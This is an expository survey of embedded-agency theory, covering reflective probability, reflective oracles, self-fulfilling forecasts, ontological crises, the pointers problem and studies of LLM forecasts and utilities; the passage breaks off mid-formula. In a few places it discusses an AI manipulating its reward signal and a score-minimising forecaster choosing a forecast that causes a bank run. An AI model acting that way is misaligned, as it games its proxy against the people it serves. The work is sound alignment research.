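The first P is the agent's actual credence, and the P inside the quotation marks is the agent's symbol for that credence. If the robot's credence that the bridge is closed is 0.53, the robot must be certain that this credence lies between 0.52 and 0.54, and also between 0.5299 and 0.5301.

Now let G be the sentence "the probability of G is below one half".

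| Credence in G | What the agent must be certain of | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Its credence in G is between 0.2 and 0.4 | G is certainly true, so the credence should be 1 |
| 0.7 | Its credence in G is between 0.6 and 0.8 | G is certainly false, so the credence should be 0 |
| 0.5 | Its credence in G is between 0.49 and 0.51, and in every narrower range around 0.5 | Nothing about which side of 0.5 it is on |

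Every value below one half leads to the contradiction in the first row, and every value above it leads to the one in the second. One half avoids both because the agent cannot learn from the principle that its credence is *exactly* one half. The agent can assign probability 0.5 to its credence being slightly below one half, and 0.5 to its being one half or slightly above. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%" in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, his announcement of the result, and gets an answer of almost exactly 30 per cent.

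The agent must be uncertain about its exact credence in G, because if it knew that the credence was exactly one half, it would be certain that G was false and would have to lower its credence to 0. Someone outside the agent can see that the credence is one half and that G is therefore false, but the agent cannot be certain of this.

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains the proof that suitable credences exist for all sentences at once. For any set of credences, there is a list of all the statements of the form "the probability of φ is between a and b" that are true of that set. There is also a collection of all the sets of credences that assign probability 1 to every statement on that list. The proof requires a set of credences that belongs to its own collection, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, guarantees that one exists.

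The theorem does not show how to find these credences, and no computer could calculate them exactly, because no computable set of probabilities is consistent with a rich enough mathematical theory. Logical induction avoids this obstacle by not requiring full consistency on any given day. A reader of the announcement also complained that the proof does not show that the credences can be defined in the agent's own language. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses Tarski's theorem to show that, for a related class of probabilities studied by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, no definition in arithmetic can cover the whole language.

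The agent's credences satisfy the reflection principle, but the agent cannot be certain of the general statement that they do without contradiction. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* later proved a stronger result. Some had hoped that an agent could start with a small credence in its own reliability and build on it by repeated updating. The proof rules this out for the version of the principle it considers, though a weaker version might still work.

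A mathematical system can prove the soundness only of weaker systems. An AI that insisted on such a proof before building a successor would therefore have to make each successor trust less mathematics than it did itself. This problem prompted the research, and Yudkowsky hoped that probabilistic self-trust would solve it, but he acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that it would. The repair does show that an agent can have consistent credences about its own credences if it accepts an arbitrarily small error.

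### Agents that reason about their equals

An agent may also reason about another agent's credences. Suppose two robots reach a one-lane bridge from opposite sides. Crossing is worth 10 to a robot if the other takes the detour and −10 if they meet, and the detour is worth 4. Each robot has the other's source code and tries to predict what the other will do by running that code. The first robot then simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither ever finishes.

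*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) removes the loop with an imaginary device. In the theory of computation, an *oracle* answers questions that programs may be unable to answer for themselves. A *reflective oracle* takes a program and a number p, and answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle always answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

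Allowing the oracle to answer at random avoids a version of the liar paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

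At the bridge, each robot asks whether crossing is worth more than the detour. To put this as a question about a program, Fallenstein and colleagues use one that simulates the bridge, other robot included, and outputs 1 with a probability that rises with the advantage of crossing. The probability is above one half exactly when crossing is better. The simulated robot just asks the oracle its own question, so nothing runs for ever. Three patterns of answers are consistent:

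| Pattern | First robot crosses | Second robot crosses | They meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first goes | Always | Never | Never |
| The second goes | Never | Always | Never |
| Both randomise | With probability 0.3 | With probability 0.3 | With probability 0.09 |

In the last row, crossing is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, the same as the detour, so each robot is willing to randomise. All three patterns are *Nash equilibria*, meaning neither robot could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that each equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it. Game theory normally has to list the players separately from the rest of the world, but here the other robot is an ordinary part of the environment.

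The robots in this example already know each other's programs, whereas *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studies players who must learn how the others behave. Each player's prior needs a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the other players' actual strategies. Because those players are Bayesian too, the set of possible strategies must contain the best responses to beliefs about that same set. Earlier researchers had found only small sets with this property and had proved several impossibility results. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a set that contains every computable strategy and a best response for every reasonable prior over the set.

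They prove that Bayesian players who know the rules of a repeated game come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium. If the players don't know the rules, the result still holds when they use *Thompson sampling*, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its credences and acts for a while as if it were true. All these strategies are *limit-computable*, which means that a computer can produce a series of approximations that converges on the right answer but cannot determine how close it has come. This is progress in principle on the grain-of-truth problem, but it does not provide a method for an agent that must act by a deadline.

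Other recent work applies the oracles to agents that predict themselves. One variant of AIXI has credences about which policy it is following, and its guarantees depend on the true policy being among its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) meets that condition with reflective oracles and with a new alternative, the reflective universal inductor. A simpler approach has AIXI treat its own actions as more data from a universal prior. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study such an agent and prove that failures often attributed to AIXI do occur. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) describes how the oracle's answers also determine which outputs receive the missing probability when a program may never produce an output.

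All the agents in these models consult the same oracle, which is a strong assumption. Suppose the robots' manufacturers approximate different oracles, where the first robot's oracle implies that the first robot goes and the second robot's oracle implies that the second goes. Both robots cross and meet in the middle, although each reasoned correctly from its own oracle's answers. The theory shows that mutually consistent beliefs exist, but separately built machines would still need some way to arrive at the same ones.

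### Forecasts that make themselves true

A single forecaster can face a similar choice. Suppose a respected institute publishes its estimate of the probability of a run on a bank, and depositors read it. A forecast above 0.5 frightens them, and the probability of a run becomes 0.9. A forecast below 0.5 calms them, and the probability becomes 0.1.

| Published forecast | Probability of a run after publication | Accurate? |
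|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |

Both 0.1 and 0.9 are accurate once published, and they get the same expected score. With a squared penalty, as in the Brier score, a forecast of 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, and so does a forecast of 0.1. More data about the bank would not help the institute choose, because the missing fact is which forecast it will publish. Accuracy gives the institute no reason to choose one over the other, although the depositors have a strong preference.

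When one forecast does score better, it may be the one that leads to the worse outcome. Suppose a calming forecast leaves the probability of a run at 0.2 instead of 0.1. An accurate forecast of 0.2 then has an expected penalty of 0.16, while a forecast of 0.9 still has an expected penalty of 0.09. A forecaster that aimed only to minimise its penalty would choose 0.9 and make a run likely, because the outcome is more predictable when the probability of a run is 0.9 than when it is 0.2.

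*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that, when a forecast can influence the outcome, every strictly proper scoring rule has cases in which an inaccurate forecast scores better in expectation than an available accurate one. Suppose the probability of a bank run is 0.3 plus half the published forecast. The only accurate forecast is 0.6, which has an expected squared-error penalty of 0.24. If the forecaster instead announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run is 0.8 and the expected penalty falls to 0.20. The paper also shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate.

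This weakens the accuracy argument for probabilistic belief, which compared credences while holding the world fixed. It also affects proposals for AI systems that only make predictions. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues want to build would have no incentive to cause a run, but it would still need some rule for choosing between 0.1 and 0.9 if people would read the answer and act on it.

### The consequences of acts the agent will not take

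Embedding also disturbs the calculation of expected utility. To choose between two acts, an agent needs to know what would happen if it took each of them, but an agent that can reason about its own program may be able to work out which one it will take. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. Suppose it knows that it will take the $10. Its credence that it takes the $5 is then 0, and the usual formula for the probability of an outcome given that act is

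cr(outcome and takes $5) / cr(takes $5) = 0/0

which has no value.

An agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

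1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The agent finds it, takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
2. The agent does not take the $10. In standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so the second half of S is true as well.
3. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the agent's own mathematics can establish this.
4. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S", it can prove S.

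So there is a proof of S, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5. The agent never discovers a mistake, because it never takes the $10.

Replacing truth with probability to handle the liar paradox does not remove the difficulty. A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* let H be the sentence "the probability of H is below 0.1". Act A pays $10 if H is false and nothing if H is true, while act B pays $5. The credence in H has to be 0.1, so A should have an expected payoff of $9. Yet the reader found credences that seem to satisfy the paper's reflection principle and still lead the agent to choose B. With these credences, the agent is certain that it will choose B and believes that H would probably be true if it chose A. The reflection principle does not constrain what the agent believes would be true if it took an act to which it gives probability 0.

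No machine can be sure that its hardware will work, but Demski and Garrabrant describe a case in which adding this uncertainty does not help. Their agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous, because it would then be malfunctioning, so it keeps going left. The agent can get real evidence if it occasionally tries each act at random and cannot predict when it will do so. But that evidence can mislead. A security guard might profit from one random theft that no interviewer could have foreseen, even though an interviewer would not have hired a guard with a settled policy of stealing.

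Agents that consult reflective oracles instead use a model of the world that takes the agent's action as an input, and they calculate what would follow if each possible action were supplied. This immediately gives the $10 the right value, because the designer has already separated the agent from the rest of the world. Demski and Garrabrant regard making that separation as most of the work. An embedded agent has to find the boundary itself, and it may have to decide whether a copy of its program elsewhere counts as part of itself.

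They say that nobody has yet given a satisfactory general account of what each act would lead to when the agent is part of the world. They do not predict that intelligent machines will leave $10 bills on the table, and they note that people have no trouble with the choice.

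## Values stated in concepts that later change

An embedded agent has to work out for itself what the world contains, and its first attempt will be partly wrong. These mistakes affect its values as well as its beliefs. The robot assigns a utility of 10 to crossing an open bridge and −10 to meeting a closed one. If it meets the barrier that stops only wheeled machines, it has no utility for that outcome.

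An agent's *ontology* is the set of concepts it uses to describe the world. A change of ontology causes trouble for all three assumptions at once, because credences and utilities are both assigned to a list of possibilities, and the agent has just learned that its list does not match the world.

### Translating utilities into a new model

When an agent replaces its ontology, its original goal may have no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of moving atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that contains no well-defined atoms, it can no longer evaluate its goal.

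AIXI avoids the crisis because it values only the reward signal it receives, and its inputs stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. The signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent might manipulate it, much as the old picture in the vault was a proxy for the diamond.

He proposes translating the utilities instead. Both models have finitely many hidden states. An action moves the model from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state gives probabilities for what the agent senses. De Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns to each new state s a probability distribution over the old states r. The new utility is then an average of old ones:

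new utility of s = Σ φ(r | s) × old utility of r, summed over every old state r

To find φ, de Blanc pairs it with a second map from old states to new ones. If one translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the answer back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will sense should also match. De Blanc chooses the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch, measured by KL divergence. The choice depends only on the structure of the models, not on the names of the states.

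He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten computer searches gave this map:

| New cell | Old counterpart | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if the old cells were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 |
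|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Cell 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Cell 2 or cell 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Cell 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | Cell 4 | 1 | 3 |

With de Blanc's goal, the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. The last column shows the result of applying his map to a different goal. The new middle cell gets a sensible value, halfway between those of its neighbours.

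De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for finite models, takes too much computation for large ones, and does not cover an agent whose sensors or motors change. Another difficulty is that the models contain no record of why a state was valuable. The method matches states by what the agent can do and sense in them, and for a wheeled robot the barrier works just like a closed bridge, so the map would probably translate "barrier" as "closed". That is right if the goal is to get the robot across. But if the owner valued an open bridge because her neighbours walk over it, the translation gives the barrier the wrong utility, since the bridge is still open to them.

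### The pointers problem

A similar gap, which John Wentworth calls the *pointers problem*, can exist from the start between a person's concepts and an AI's. *The Pointers Problem* models a person as an expected-utility maximiser whose picture of the world consists mostly of *latent variables*, things the person infers rather than observes directly, such as trees or other people's happiness. The person's utility depends on the true values of these variables, not on the person's estimates of them. For example, someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even if they will never find out.

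Yet the variables belong to the person's model, and some may correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, and not merely to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do to help. If it adopts the person's model, its predictions will be wrong, but if it uses its own, the person's utility function will be missing an input. Improving the AI's model does not help, because the mistake is in the person's model.

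If the AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking, the person will not mark down a world for a distant massacre that the pictures leave out, and the AI may learn that people want massacres kept out of the news. If the AI instead asks people to rank its actions, they would have to foresee the consequences, and their model of the world may not include some of those actions, just as premodern people had no concept of genetic engineering. Observing a person's choices does not reveal how much they care about strangers whom those choices never affect.

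Some concepts clearly have counterparts. The word "tree" picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree helps to predict what others are like. An AI with a very different model would probably still notice the pattern. It is unclear which latent variables have such counterparts and what would count as one. In the vault example, Christiano and colleagues assumed that some translation exists, but here there may not be one. Teleosemantics may explain what a concept refers to, but it doesn't explain what to do when a concept refers to nothing.

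### Jeffrey and Bolker's alternative

Abram Demski blames part of the difficulty on a common picture of utility. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, he calls this picture *reductive utility* and gives it three tenets:

1. The possibilities an agent has beliefs about are complete physical configurations of the universe, or worlds.
2. A utility function assigns a number to each world.
3. A computer program can calculate that number to any desired accuracy.

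If the universe is made of quarks and an agent values beauty, the second tenet requires its utility function to detect beauty in arrangements of quarks. An agent that has never heard of quarks could not have such a function, and an agent that replaced quarks with something else in its theory of physics would need a new one.

Demski prefers to begin with what the agent can think about. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, mentioned earlier as an alternative to Savage's, does this by giving each statement both a credence and a *desirability*, which is how good the agent would expect things to be if the statement were true. Tables and quarks have equal standing, because the agent infers both from experience. The main rule covers two statements A and B that cannot both be true:

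des(A or B) = [cr(A) × des(A) + cr(B) × des(B)] / [cr(A) + cr(B)]

In this theory the robot's own acts are statements too. Suppose it has a credence of 0.5 that it will cross, and a credence of 0.2 that the bridge is closed whatever it does. "It crosses and the bridge is open" then has a credence of 0.4 and a desirability of 10, while "it crosses and the bridge is closed" has 0.1 and −10:

des(it crosses) = (0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10)) / 0.5 = 6

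This equals the expected utility of crossing in the original calculation. The 10 can itself be an average. If the customer is at home in three quarters of the cases where the robot gets across, those cases might be worth 12 and the rest 4, which average to 10. Each part can be divided further, and Bolker's axioms assume that this division never ends, so the agent never has to evaluate a complete world.

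A new concept can therefore be added without changing the old values. Suppose the robot treats the barrier as one kind of closure, and divides its probability of 0.1 for "it crosses and the bridge is closed" into 0.06 for a full closure and 0.04 for a barrier. To keep the old desirability of −10, it might assign the two parts −12 and −7, or −4 and −19, since both pairs average to −10 when weighted by probability. The rule permits any such pair and gives no reason to choose one over another, so most of the translation into the new concepts still has to be done.

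### What the theorem requires

Bolker's theorem derives the credences and desirabilities from preferences between statements. The preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy two further axioms. One of these, *averaging*, requires the agent to rank "A or B" between A and B when it prefers one to the other and they cannot both be true. In an example from *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, someone who prefers one museum to another should rank "one museum or the other" between them.

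The second axiom, *impartiality*, concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose A and B are equally good and C is better. The agent should be indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C" exactly when A and B are equally probable, since combining C with a more probable alternative lowers the value of the combination more. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result whichever C the agent uses. Broome (1990) points out in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that this explanation already relies on expected utility, which the axiom is supposed to help derive, though he thinks Savage's corresponding axiom has the same defect. The axiom is needed because averaging alone allows preferences that fit no pair of credences and desirabilities, as Bolker explains in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*.

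Averaging is much weaker than the independence axiom, because independence covers gambles with any probabilities, while averaging combines statements using only the agent's actual credences. Bolker and Jeffrey's theory also doesn't use the impossible acts in Savage's proof, because they thought it unreasonable to ask an agent to rank such acts.

The main objection to their theory is that it treats an act as evidence. Broome uses the case of two selfish twins who think alike and must each act nicely or nastily, without seeing what the other does. Each gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose each is 90 per cent confident that the other will make the same choice. Acting nicely then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and acting nastily has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But neither twin's choice affects the other's,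 and each gets more by acting nastily, whatever the other does. Most decision theorists conclude that the theory is wrong to recommend acting nicely.

Broome replies that Jeffrey and Bolker's framework still works as a theory of value. A twin who learned that she was about to act nicely would be right to be pleased, because her sister would probably act nicely too. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* likewise separates the framework from the rule for choosing, and notes that one can combine it with a rule that counts only what an act causes. This defence seems fair, but it means the averaging formula does not by itself determine what an agent should do.

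### Beliefs and values that preferences cannot separate

Preferences between statements usually do not fix credences and desirabilities separately. Given one pair that fits, anyone can choose constants a, b, c and d and construct another:

cr′(A) = cr(A) × (c × des(A) + d)

des′(A) = (a × des(A) + b) / (c × des(A) + d)

The constants must make ad − bc positive, keep every new credence positive, and give a tautology a credence of 1. Taking a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.04 and d = 0.8 for the robot gives:

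| Statement | Credence | Desirability | New credence | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It crosses and the bridge is open | 0.40 | 10 | 0.48 | 8.3 |
| It crosses and the bridge is closed | 0.10 | −10 | 0.04 | −25 |
| It crosses | 0.50 | 6 | 0.52 | 5.8 |
| It takes the detour | 0.50 | 4 | 0.48 | 4.2 |

Both pairs rank the statements in the same order. But if the robot crosses, the probability that it meets a closed bridge is 20 per cent in the first pair and about 8 per cent in the second, where a closed bridge is worse by enough to offset the lower probability. Watching the robot learn does not help to distinguish the pairs, because after it conditionalises on E, its preference between A and B is its old preference between "A and E" and "B and E", which both pairs already fit.

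Savage's theory avoids this by using additional preferences, about gambles that attach any outcome to any state, and by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, the credences are unique in one case, when desirability has no upper or lower limit. c × des(A) + d must then stay positive however large or negative des(A) is, so c must be 0. The theory allows unlimited desirabilities because the agent cannot construct the St Petersburg gamble out of chances it does not believe in.

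The ambiguity matters for an AI that is supposed to pursue its owner's values using better information than she has. It would have to know which part of her preferences came from her beliefs, so that it could correct that part and leave the rest alone.

An experimenter who can change the environment and already knows the agent's utilities can infer more about its beliefs. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that shows how to recover an agent's causal model from the points at which its choices switch. For example, suppose the experimenter sets the chance that the bridge is closed and tells the robot what it is. If the robot's utilities are 10 for crossing, −10 for failing to cross and 4 for taking the detour, it should switch to the detour when that chance reaches 0.3. If it switches at 0.2, it must believe that even an open bridge lets it across only 87.5 per cent of the time.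 The experimenter could not infer this without knowing the utilities.

### A button to press some day

Demski argues against computability, the third tenet of reductive utility, with the example of an agent that gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program could try to calculate the utility of a whole history by checking each day for a press. It would return 10 if it found one, but it would search forever if there were none. After a million days without a press, the utility could still be 10 or −10, so no program can calculate this utility function even approximately. Reductive utility therefore rules out this preference, even though the preference is easy to understand.

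An agent that works with desirabilities needs only a credence that it will press the button, which it can update each day. Suppose it begins with a credence of 0.2 that it will never press, 0.4 that it will press on the first day, 0.2 on the second, 0.1 on the third and so on:

| Days without a press | Credence that it will ever press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
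| 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.11 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 0.004 | −9.9 |

Each row takes only a little arithmetic. Pressing now guarantees 10, so the agent presses at once.

Demski wants to go further and replace the axioms with logical induction. The agent could then revise its expectations in any way that efficient traders cannot exploit, and it would keep estimating the value of some quantity instead of using a utility function. But if each day's delay brings a small benefit, the agent might never press the button while always believing that it eventually will. It would not be proved wrong on any particular day, and logical induction does not guarantee correct beliefs about questions that no program can settle. Demski accepts that the people who built such a system might object strongly to its behaviour, but he leaves open how they could give it feedback that prevents the mistake.

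In a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Kosoy doubts that agents need uncomputable utilities and thinks theorists should understand the computable case first. She also argues that the desirabilities in the button example are computable only because Demski chose convenient credences. Suppose a random computer program is picked at the start, and someone presses the button on day n exactly if the program halts after n steps. Any given day is easy to simulate by running the program. But the probability that anyone ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts, called Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. So desirabilities can be uncomputable too. Demski later acknowledged that he had combined three separate points, about beliefs, utilities and computability, into a false dichotomy for illustration.

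Kosoy agrees with him that ontology is a real problem, but thinks Jeffrey and Bolker only hint at a solution. A full solution would specify the language in which the agent forms its statements and how observations change the desirability of those statements, and would include a proof of something useful about the resulting agent. The barrier example supports her, since the averaging rule barely constrained the two new desirabilities.

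She also denies that the problem requires giving up utility functions. Her theory, *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, keeps them but replaces ordinary expectations with infra-Bayesian ones, which use sets of probability distributions. She concedes that it has drawbacks, mainly a *monotonicity* principle. Roughly, the agent's utility depends on which computations the universe runs, and under this principle an additional computation can never lower that utility. If computations can involve suffering, this severely restricts an agent meant to prevent it.

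### Concepts that two minds must share

Sometimes an old concept survives in the new model, and the agent can keep the part of its utility function that uses it. For example, an agent that learns about atoms can still have the concept of a bridge. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study when a concept must survive. They consider two Bayesian agents that make the same predictions about what they can observe but explain them with different latent variables, and look for conditions under which one agent's variable must be a function of the other's.

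Their answer is a *natural latent*. In the simplest case, the agents observe two things, and a latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once the value of the variable is known, neither observation gives any further information about the other.
- *Redundancy*: either observation alone is enough to determine the variable.

Suppose cameras at the north and south ends of a bridge each show clearly whether it is closed, and otherwise record only unrelated details such as passing birds. "The bridge is closed" is then a natural latent. Suppose a second agent's variables also account for everything the two cameras have in common. If those variables left an even chance that the bridge was closed, each camera would show it closed half the time, and because nothing else connects the cameras, they would disagree half the time. But they never disagree, so the second agent's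 variables must determine whether the bridge is closed, even if the agent has no word for "bridge".

Wentworth and Lorell prove that, without further assumptions, no conditions more general than these guarantee a translation. The result also holds when there are small errors, so cameras that are nearly always right are accurate enough, but the robot's original sensor is wrong too often.

The guarantee covers less than the pointers problem requires. It holds only if both agents make the same predictions, but an AI may be useful precisely because it predicts better than its owner. The second agent's variables must also account for what the observations have in common. A concept that fails these conditions may still have a translation, but isn't guaranteed one. For example, "safe for my neighbours to walk on" might depend partly on rotten timber that neither camera shows, and the owner may care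 more about that timber than about anything the cameras show.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* addresses the same question and, in Levine's description, is about how an agent's concepts condense out of its predictive state. Like natural latents, it starts from prediction, so neither theory helps much with a value such as the happiness of ghosts if the concept of a ghost predicts nothing.

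## What measurements of present AI systems show

Anyone who wants to apply natural latents or condensation to a real AI system must first find out what the system predicts. As earlier examples showed, different combinations of credences and utilities can lead to exactly the same choices, so observing behaviour is not enough. Researchers therefore assume they know the agent's goal and infer its beliefs from its choices, ask a language model to state its forecasts and preferences, or examine the system's internal states.

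### World-models recovered from competent behaviour

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that copes with enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Such a model gives the probabilities of events and predicts what would happen if someone intervened to change one of them.

The report "closed" and a closed bridge usually occur together. Suppose an engineer tells the robot that he has jammed the sensor so that it always reports "closed". The report then carries no information, so the robot should go back to its credence of 0.2 and cross, which is worth 6, while the detour is worth 4. If he instead tells the robot that he has barricaded the bridge, it should take the detour. To respond correctly to both changes, the robot must know that the state of the bridge causes the report and not the reverse. The probabilities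 of the two occurring together are consistent with either causal direction.

The proof repeats the switching method described earlier, and each switch gives an equation for one unknown probability. The theorem has several conditions:

- The experimenter knows the agent's utility function.
- The agent's act does not alter the facts that determine its payoff. A robot's decision to cross, for example, does not open the bridge.
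- The agent knows which change has occurred. Its expected utility is then within δ of the best possible, for every change in a broad class that includes fixing a variable, shifting it, hiding it from the agent and mixing such changes at random.
- Some change in the environment's probabilities would alter the best policy.

If δ is 0, the experimenter can recover the causal links and probabilities for every variable that affects the agent's utility, with rare exceptions. For example, a variable that changes only the spread of the payoffs leaves their average the same, so the experimenter cannot detect it from an expected-utility maximiser's choices. If δ is small, the errors grow in proportion to it, and the experimenter may miss weak causal links.

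The second theorem concerns agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Suppose a gate opens with probability P each time a robot tries it. An experimenter sets the robot the goal of pressing one of two buttons, then trying the gate 100 times. It succeeds if it presses A and gets through at most k times, or presses B and gets through more than k times. Raising k makes A more likely to succeed, so a capable robot will switch from B to A when k reaches about 100P. A switch at 80 therefore suggests that P is about 0.8.

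Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turn this into a general procedure. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, that the agent can see the current state and does not randomise, and that it can get from any state to any other. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, on every goal with up to n steps. Its policy then determines each transition probability P to within

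√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.8 and δ is 0.5, the error is at most 0.08 for goals of 101 steps and 0.008 for goals of 10,001 steps. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. The bound is weaker for rare events, where a small absolute error can be many times the true probability.

Richens and colleagues also prove that these results do not apply to an agent that cares only about the outcome of its next action. They construct a policy that is optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities cannot be inferred from the policy.

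The procedure was tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents mastered longer goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny compared with anything a language model deals with.

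Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act at random or cannot see the whole state. For random policies, δ must be below one half. This is because a robot in the gate example that tosses a coin to choose between the two buttons succeeds half the time, which is at least half as often as the best agent could, but its choices carry no information about P. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

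These results avoid a weakness of Savage's theorem, which can assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts completely at random and may have learned nothing. Richens and colleagues instead recover the true probabilities of the environment from an agent's success in it. But their theorem shows only that the policy contains this information, not where the agent stores it or whether the agent uses it to plan. The recovered model may also differ from the agent's own unless the agent acts nearly optimally by its own beliefs, which the experimenter has to assume.

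### Forecasts that an arbitrageur could exploit

An economist can learn people's credences by paying them according to the Brier score. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this does not work on a language model, which cannot receive the money and may not want it. Studies of models' forecasts therefore usually rely on the probabilities the models state when asked.

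In "Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" (2024), Daniel Paleka and colleagues test whether those probabilities fit together. They open with the example of a forecaster that gives each of the two main American parties a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election, the same mistake as the robot with credences of 0.6 in both "open" and "closed". Their system generates forecasting questions, builds logically related questions such as negations and conjunctions, and asks a model each one separately. It then calculates the profit an arbitrageur could guarantee from the model's answers.

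The arbitrageur replaces the model's forecasts with consistent ones and earns the improvement in their score. Suppose the model gives a statement probability p and its negation probability q. With a logarithmic score, the largest guaranteed profit is

−2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

which is zero when p and q add up to 1. For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6, the arbitrageur substitutes 0.5 and 0.5 and earns about 0.04 whichever statement is true. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.9 would earn him about 1.02. The measure therefore gives a Dutch book a size, so that researchers can compare a small inconsistency with a large one.

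The study tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o. Their forecasts were inconsistent in ways that allowed arbitrage, and the models that allowed less of it tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. This makes the test useful for questions about the distant future, where nobody can yet check the forecasts. But a forecaster that answers "50 per cent" to every question and to its negation also passes this check, even though its answers carry no information about the events.

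A model that obeys the axioms at one time may still update incorrectly. In "Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models" (2025), Linlu Qiu and colleagues had language models recommend flights to a simulated user over several rounds. After each round, the model saw which flight the user preferred and could infer how much the user cared about price or travel time. A Bayesian program kept improving over the rounds, while the language models mostly improved little after the first. Training them to imitate the Bayesian program's guesses made them better at this task and at related ones.

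That result suggests that poor updating is at least partly due to training. It does not show that the trained models hold credences over the user's preferences and conditionalise on each choice, because they might have learned a shortcut that gives similar recommendations. The flight task also has so few variables that an exact Bayesian answer is easy to calculate, whereas most of a language model's tasks have no such answer for it to imitate.

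### Utilities fitted to stated choices

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in "Utility Engineering" (2025) that larger language models have more coherent preferences. They gave models pairs of outcomes described in a sentence each and asked which one they preferred. They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

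Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

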